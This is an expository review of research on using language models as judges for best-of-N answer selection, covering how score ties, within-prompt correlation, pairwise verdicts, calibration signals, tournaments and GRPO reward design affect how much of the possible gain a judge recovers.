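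Researchers asked 248 people to classify 1,000 small, blurry images, most of them chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. For each image, annotators gave the most likely of ten categories and its probability, and marked any categories they considered impossible. They could also add a second category with a probability. The researchers turned these answers into soft labels, which spread the probability over several categories.

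Image classifiers trained on soft labels from about six annotators per image performed about as well as those trained on single labels from 51 annotators per image. Their cross-entropy, which measures how far a classifier's probabilities are from people's (lower is better), was 1.28 and 1.29 respectively. But each soft label took 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 for a single label, so six soft labels took 192 seconds per image and 51 single labels took about 92. The method therefore needs fewer annotators but more total time, and makes most sense where suitable annotators are scarce, as in medicine.

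Much of the benefit may come from naming a second category, not from the probabilities. When the researchers ignored the probabilities and split the weight equally between the two categories, cross-entropy was 1.30, well within the margin of error. They estimate that collecting only the two categories, a format that resembles a response set, would take 77 seconds per image for six people, less time than collecting the 51 single labels.

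The probabilities also mixed annotators' own confidence with their predictions of other people's answers. Collins and colleagues asked annotators to consider how 100 other people would respond, so someone who was certain of the answer might still have reported 70% because they expected others to get it wrong. That number may be more useful than the annotator's own confidence for training a model on human opinion, but not for deciding whether to trust that annotator's label.

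D K and Hatzel's later study of AI outputs used a simpler confidence report, in which the annotators and the judge, GPT-5, each rated their confidence from 1 to 5. When GPT-5 reported a 5, it agreed with 97% of the choices for which annotators also reported a 5, but with only about 67% of those given the lowest confidence rating the annotators used. Counting every disagreement equally would therefore penalize the judge for not matching labels that the annotators themselves doubted.

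## Choosing the best of several answers

A system that writes four answers to a question but shows the user only one must choose one even when the ratings tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, by Eddie Landesberg, measures how much of the benefit of writing several answers remains after that choice.

### What a tie costs

Suppose the four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect judge picks the first. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system has to choose at random and gets 0.74 on average, the same as if it had written only one answer.

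Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that a judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's pick} - \text{quality of a random pick}}{\text{quality of the best answer} - \text{quality of a random pick}},$$

with each quality averaged over all prompts. In the example, recovery is zero. If the judge tied only the first two answers at the top, the average pick would be worth 0.80 and recovery would be 37%. A judge that always picked the 0.70 answer would do worse than chance, at −27%.

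### Agreement overall and within a prompt

Evaluators often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across all the answers to all the prompts. A judge can do well on this test and still be useless for choosing among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones from every model, and a judge whose scores reflect only this difference between prompts will correlate highly with the reference scores.

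Within-prompt correlation removes differences between prompts by subtracting the prompt's average from each score, separately for the judge and the reference, and correlating what is left. In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variance in reference scores was between prompts. A judge that gave every answer to a prompt the same score, equal to their average reference score, would have an overall correlation of 0.90 ($\sqrt{0.81}$) but a recovery of zero.

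Tie-aware agreement is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the better answer, counting each tie as half. Leaving ties out can make a judge look much more useful than it is. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judges with workers' ratings of AI responses. One judge, Llama-3.3-70B, gave the two responses different scores in only 5.1% of pairs. It agreed with the workers on 63.1% of those pairs, but its tie-aware agreement across all pairs was 50.7%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

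### Five thousand prompts

Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. Two answers came from the same 70-billion-parameter model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger model. According to the paper, GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores.

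The scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts. About 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Recovery was 21%, and the judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

The result depends heavily on which answers are compared. The data also include a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, and adding it raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, even though the judge was no better at telling the four ordinary answers apart. A team that tests its judge on a mixture of good and terrible answers can therefore expect it to do worse when all the candidates are decent.

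In practice, the candidates often all come from one model with one set of instructions. Landesberg tested this case on 24 prompts with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The overall correlation was fairly high, at 0.70, but recovery was only 2%. With so few prompts, the true recovery could be much higher.

### Asking for a winner

Landesberg also took 7,000 pairs of answers and compared the preferences implied by single scores with direct verdicts of A, B or tie.

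| | Single scores | A, B or tie |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement when there is a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Tie-aware agreement | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

When the scores tied but one answer was better, the direct verdict was right 78.5% of the time, from 66% when the difference in quality was smallest to 94% when it was largest. Ties dropped partly because the judge was instructed to call a tie only if the answers were "truly indistinguishable".

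The 7,000 pairs include 500 controls in which one answer is deliberately bad, and both formats gave the right result on nearly all of these. Recovery here equals twice the tie-aware agreement minus one, so every pair counts equally, however large the difference in quality. This lets us estimate recovery without the controls, which falls to about 15% for single scores and 58% for direct verdicts. The controls therefore inflate both figures but do not create the gap between them.

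The advantage disappeared in a separate test where judges chose among four answers, which takes more than one comparison. Landesberg had them compare all six pairs and pick the answer with the best record.

| Judge | Prompts | Single scores | All six pairs | Four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Comparing all six pairs used more than twice as many tokens as scoring and recovered less of the possible gain. Comparing four pairs, which was meant to match the compute used for scoring, also did worse than scoring. But four comparisons did slightly better than six for both judges. Extra verdicts from the same judge should normally help, so chance probably has a large effect on the results in these small samples.

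A larger analysis suggests the opposite. On 3,741 prompts for which Landesberg had some pairwise verdicts, combining the verdicts gave a recovery of 51%, compared with 21% for scores. But hardly any of these prompts had all six verdicts, and Landesberg calls the result exploratory.

### Stronger judges and a doubt about the main result

Five other judges scored the answers to a sample of 500 prompts, again one answer at a time.

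| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 19% |

The best judge recovered more from single scores than the direct verdicts did in the 7,000 pairs. How often the other four judges tied doesn't explain the differences among them. Claude Sonnet 4 tied slightly more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash but recovered twice as much. A tie between two nearly equal answers does little harm, so it matters which answers a judge ties as well as how often.

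Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation, $\rho$, for every judge in the table. The two would be equal if quality and scores both followed bell curves and there were no ties. The highest of four scores would then average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, as would the quality of the best answer. The answer with the highest score would have an expected quality $1.03\rho$ standard deviations above the mean, so recovery would be $\rho$. This rule predicts 27% recovery in the main test, 6 points more than the judge achieved. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and to departures from the bell curve.

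The judge in the main result may not have been GPT-5. The answers and reference scores come from an earlier paper, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which used GPT-5's ratings from 0 to 100 as the reference scores and GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model, as the judge. The later paper says its main judge was GPT-5 at temperature 0. But Landesberg and Narayan report that GPT-5 did not offer that setting when they ran their experiment, and that they ran GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 0.

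Other results also suggest that the main scores may have come from the cheaper model, GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-5's single scores recovered 79.8% in the 40-prompt test, nearly four times the main figure. In Landesberg's test of GPT-4.1-nano, its scores correlated with GPT-5.2's at 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, almost the same as in the main result.

If they did, the comparison on 7,000 pairs may have changed the judge as well as the method. It would have compared single scores from a weak judge with direct verdicts from GPT-5, which also supplied the reference. Much of the jump from 21% to 61% could then come from the better judge. The tests in which the same judge clearly did both tasks, on 100 and 40 prompts, found no advantage for direct verdicts.

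For every model that gave scores, the reference is GPT-5's judgment of the answers, because no person rated them. This probably helps GPT-5.2 in the table, since models from the same family may favor similar answers. A recovery of 69% means that GPT-5.2 mostly picks answers that GPT-5 also favors, and users might choose differently.

### More score levels

To find out how much a coarse scale costs, Landesberg simulated judges with the same amount of noise but different numbers of score levels.

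| Score levels | Tie-aware agreement | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 | 60.9% | 51.1% |
| 20 | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| 100 | 61.8% | 57.3% |
| Continuous | 61.8% | 57.6% |

Going from 5 levels to 20 recovers another 14 points, but going from 20 to 100 adds only 2.4. Twenty levels would therefore be nearly enough if a judge spread its scores over them, but the real judge did not. If it had used 20 values evenly and independently, only 5% of pairs would have tied. In fact 67% did, so it must usually have used just one or two values for the answers to any one prompt. Telling such a judge to score from 0 to 1,000 might make no difference.

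Landesberg also rounded the real scores to 20 levels, and recovery stayed at 20.7%. The scores already took only about 20 values, so rounding barely changed them. The test therefore can't support Landesberg's conclusion that coarse scores are only part of the problem.

Taking the mean of the grade distribution breaks ties without a new scale. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare records of AI agents' attempts at command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench V2 benchmark. Ordinary grades from Gemini 2.5 Flash tied on 26.7% of the comparisons, and the means never tied. A single mean was 74.7% accurate, about the same as the average of 16 ordinary grades.

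In one of their examples of breaking ties, an agent had to rewrite a slow database query to return the same results faster. In one attempt, the agent checked the new query against the original database and succeeded. In the other, it skipped that check and failed. The judge rated the two attempts 100 times.

| Method | Right | Tie | Wrong | Tie-aware agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely grade, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56% |
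| Mean, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69% |
| Mean, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77% |

The mean is more accurate overall, but it picks the failed attempt in 31 of the 100 runs, which the ordinary grade never does. Repeating the ordinary grade would help a lot here. If each run has a 12% chance of favouring the right attempt and no chance of favouring the wrong one, averaging 16 runs would identify the right attempt 87% of the time and tie otherwise. This pair was chosen as an illustration, and on most pairs the coarse grades do make mistakes.

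Kwok and colleagues then used the means to choose among whole attempts, with 20 levels, eight repetitions and three separate criteria. GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. A random attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time and the chosen attempt 86.5%, while at least one of the five succeeded on 92.1% of tasks. Choosing by the means therefore recovered 38% of the possible gain over a random attempt. On a set of software bugs, with one attempt from each of three models, the corresponding figures were 76.1%, 78.2% and 84.4%, a recovery of 25%. Always using the best of those three models would have given 76.8%.

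### Recalibrating the scores

If a judge's scores are too high or too bunched, an evaluator can use a labelled sample to make them more accurate, but this does not help the system choose between answers. For example, if answers scored 85 in the sample have an average quality of 0.72 and those scored 90 average 0.80, the evaluator replaces each score with the matching average. Two answers that both scored 85 then both get 0.72, so the system still has to pick one at random. An answer that scored 90 still beats one that scored 85, even if the judge had them the wrong way round.

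This holds for any conversion that uses only the score and never reverses the order. Landesberg recalibrated the five judges' scores this way. Their overall correlation rose by 23% on average, and recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

A conversion that also uses answer length can break ties, because two answers with the same score usually differ in length. This conversion raised average recovery by 2.6 points, but agreement on which of two answers was better fell by 3.7 points. Length doesn't always indicate the better answer.

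Recalibration is more useful for comparing systems, and a judge that is of little use for picking an answer can still be good enough for a leaderboard. Landesberg and Narayan averaged the scores of each of five systems over many prompts, so errors on individual answers largely cancelled out. The raw scores put 90.9% of the pairs of systems in the right order. Recalibration with answer length raised this to 94.4% and cut the error in the systems' average scores by about 70%.

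### Which cases to send to a better judge

A judge that reports its confidence could make the easy choices itself and pass the hard ones on. Landesberg compared three confidence signals for verdicts on 490 pairs: a confidence report from 1 to 5, the token probabilities of "A" and "B", and a stated probability that A is better.

| Probability range | Stated probability | Share A really won | Token probability | Share A really won |
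|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

When the token probability that A would win was 98%, A won only 61% of the time. The average error over the five ranges was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated probabilities. These averages count every range equally, but most of the token probabilities fell in the two extreme ranges, where the errors were 0.29 and 0.37, so the typical error of a token probability was probably larger than 0.27.

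Landesberg gives no comparable error for the 1-to-5 reports, which are not probabilities. The paper recommends stated probabilities rather than either alternative, but its evidence against the 1-to-5 scale is weak. Stated probabilities also seem less reliable in the middle of the range, since A won less often when the judge put its chances at 69% than at 43%.

Good calibration would not be enough to decide which prompts need a better judge. The expected gain from a second opinion is

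$$P(\text{first judge is wrong}) \times \text{average loss when it is wrong}.$$

Suppose one prompt has a 40% chance of an error with a loss of 0.05, and another has a 10% chance of an error with a loss of 0.20. The two are equally worth checking because the expected loss is 0.02 for each, although the judge should be far more confident about the second.

Landesberg tested this with scores instead of pairwise verdicts. A small margin between the top two scores was an almost useless sign that a prompt should go to the better judge. The top two scores were equal on 99% of prompts, and where the margin was large, mistakes were rarer but tended to be more serious. Two better signals were how much the scores varied when the judge repeated them five times and the width of a 95% confidence interval that the judge stated with each score. Each had a correlation of 0.26 with the gain from a second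 opinion, compared with 0.01 for the margin.

In a test on 500 prompts, a quarter of the prompts could go to the better judge, whose choice counted as correct by definition. Average quality was 0.798 when these prompts were chosen at random, 0.800 when they were those with the smallest margins, and 0.808 when they were those with the widest intervals. A perfect choice of prompts would have given 0.836. Choosing by interval width therefore achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over random choice, even though the intervals contained the judge's target only 74% of the time instead of 95%. Asking for intervals roughly doubled the length of the judge's output. The test did not include the three signals for pairwise verdicts, so we don't know whether a stated probability would do better. None of these signals has the guarantee that Jung and colleagues' escalation method provides.

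Averaging repeated scores also reduces ties. With five scores per answer, ties for the top score fell from 99% of prompts to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, which suggests that breaking many of these ties led to the wrong choice or made little difference. The 48.4% starting figure is oddly high for a judge that ties on almost every prompt, so the paper probably counts accuracy differently in this test. Repeating the scores for only the top two answers, and only when they were close, gave most of the improvement with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

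### Larger sets of answers

Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 comparisons, so many systems use a knockout tournament, which needs only seven. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* tested both methods on problems with eight candidate solutions. The knockout winner was correct 70% of the time, while the solution with the most wins across all 28 comparisons was correct 75.7% of the time. At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 80% of the problems.

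The paper concludes that a knockout captures most of the available information, because its judges prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one 87.9% of the time. But a lone correct solution among eight has to win three rounds, which it does only 68% of the time ($0.879^3$) if its chances in each round are independent. Comparing every pair closed more than half of the gap between the knockout and the maximum, but took four times as many calls.

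Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, compared judging formats at equal dollar cost. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B each wrote 128 answers per problem, then scored their own answers one at a time, in pairs of similar strength, or in random groups of four. The pairing method came from *$V_1$* (2026), which found that pairwise judging beat single scores on programming problems.

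On maths and puzzles, groups of four reached a peak accuracy 2 to 7 percentage points above the better of the other two formats. On programming problems, all three formats reached about the same peak, so the advantage of pairs over single scores disappeared at equal cost. Groups cost less than pairs because the judge reads each answer once per round, alongside three others, whereas comparing all the pairs among four answers requires reading each answer three times.

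Even the best format fell short of the maximum by an average of 14 points, and Buvanesh and colleagues explain why spending more doesn't close the gap. Suppose the judge ranks a wrong answer above a correct one with probability $p$. They split this error into two parts:

$$p = p^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first part of the error is squared bias, and the second is variance, which is large when the verdict changes from one run to the next. If the probability $p$ of a wrong verdict on a pair is 0.3, squared bias is 0.09 and variance is 0.21, so most of the error is inconsistency. Averaging repeated scores makes the judge's verdicts more consistent, which moves $p$ towards 0 on some pairs and towards 1 on others. The variance disappears in both cases, but the judge is now wrong every time on pairs where $p = 1$. As spending grows, bias makes up an estimated 91% to 99% of the remaining error.

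Judging several answers together produced less bias than scoring them one at a time. But on the programming problems, groups of eight produced more bias than groups of four, perhaps because eight programs are too many to compare at once. Pairing answers of similar strength gave less consistent rankings than grouping them at random, but it produced the least bias on those problems.

### Ratings as rewards in training

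Training can also depend on differences between answers to the same prompt. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, a model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The strength of the push for answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

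If the judge gives every answer the same score, the score has no effect on which answers training favours, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves. Scores that are almost tied may be worse. With scores of 90, 90, 90 and 91, the last answer gets a push of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Scores of 10, 10, 10 and 100 give the same numbers, so dividing by $\sigma$ makes an accidental one-point difference affect training as much as a 90-point one. *ArenaRL* (2026) argues that this becomes more common as a model improves, because its answers become more alike and the judge's noise accounts for more of the difference between their scores.

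Comparing answers within the group avoids some of this but takes more judge calls. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), models trained to write long texts reached an average score of 39.0 when rewards came from single scores and 46.3 when they came from comparing all pairs. A tournament among groups of answers raised the average to 52.3 with 21 judge calls per prompt, compared with 28 for all pairs.

The format can also change which judge looks better. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested the model Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite as judges for reinforcement learning. Flash was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than Flash-Lite when ranking a group of descriptions, but 1.8 points less accurate when scoring them one at a time. When scoring, Flash gave so many descriptions a 0 or a 9 that half of the pairs tied, compared with only 2.7% in its rankings.
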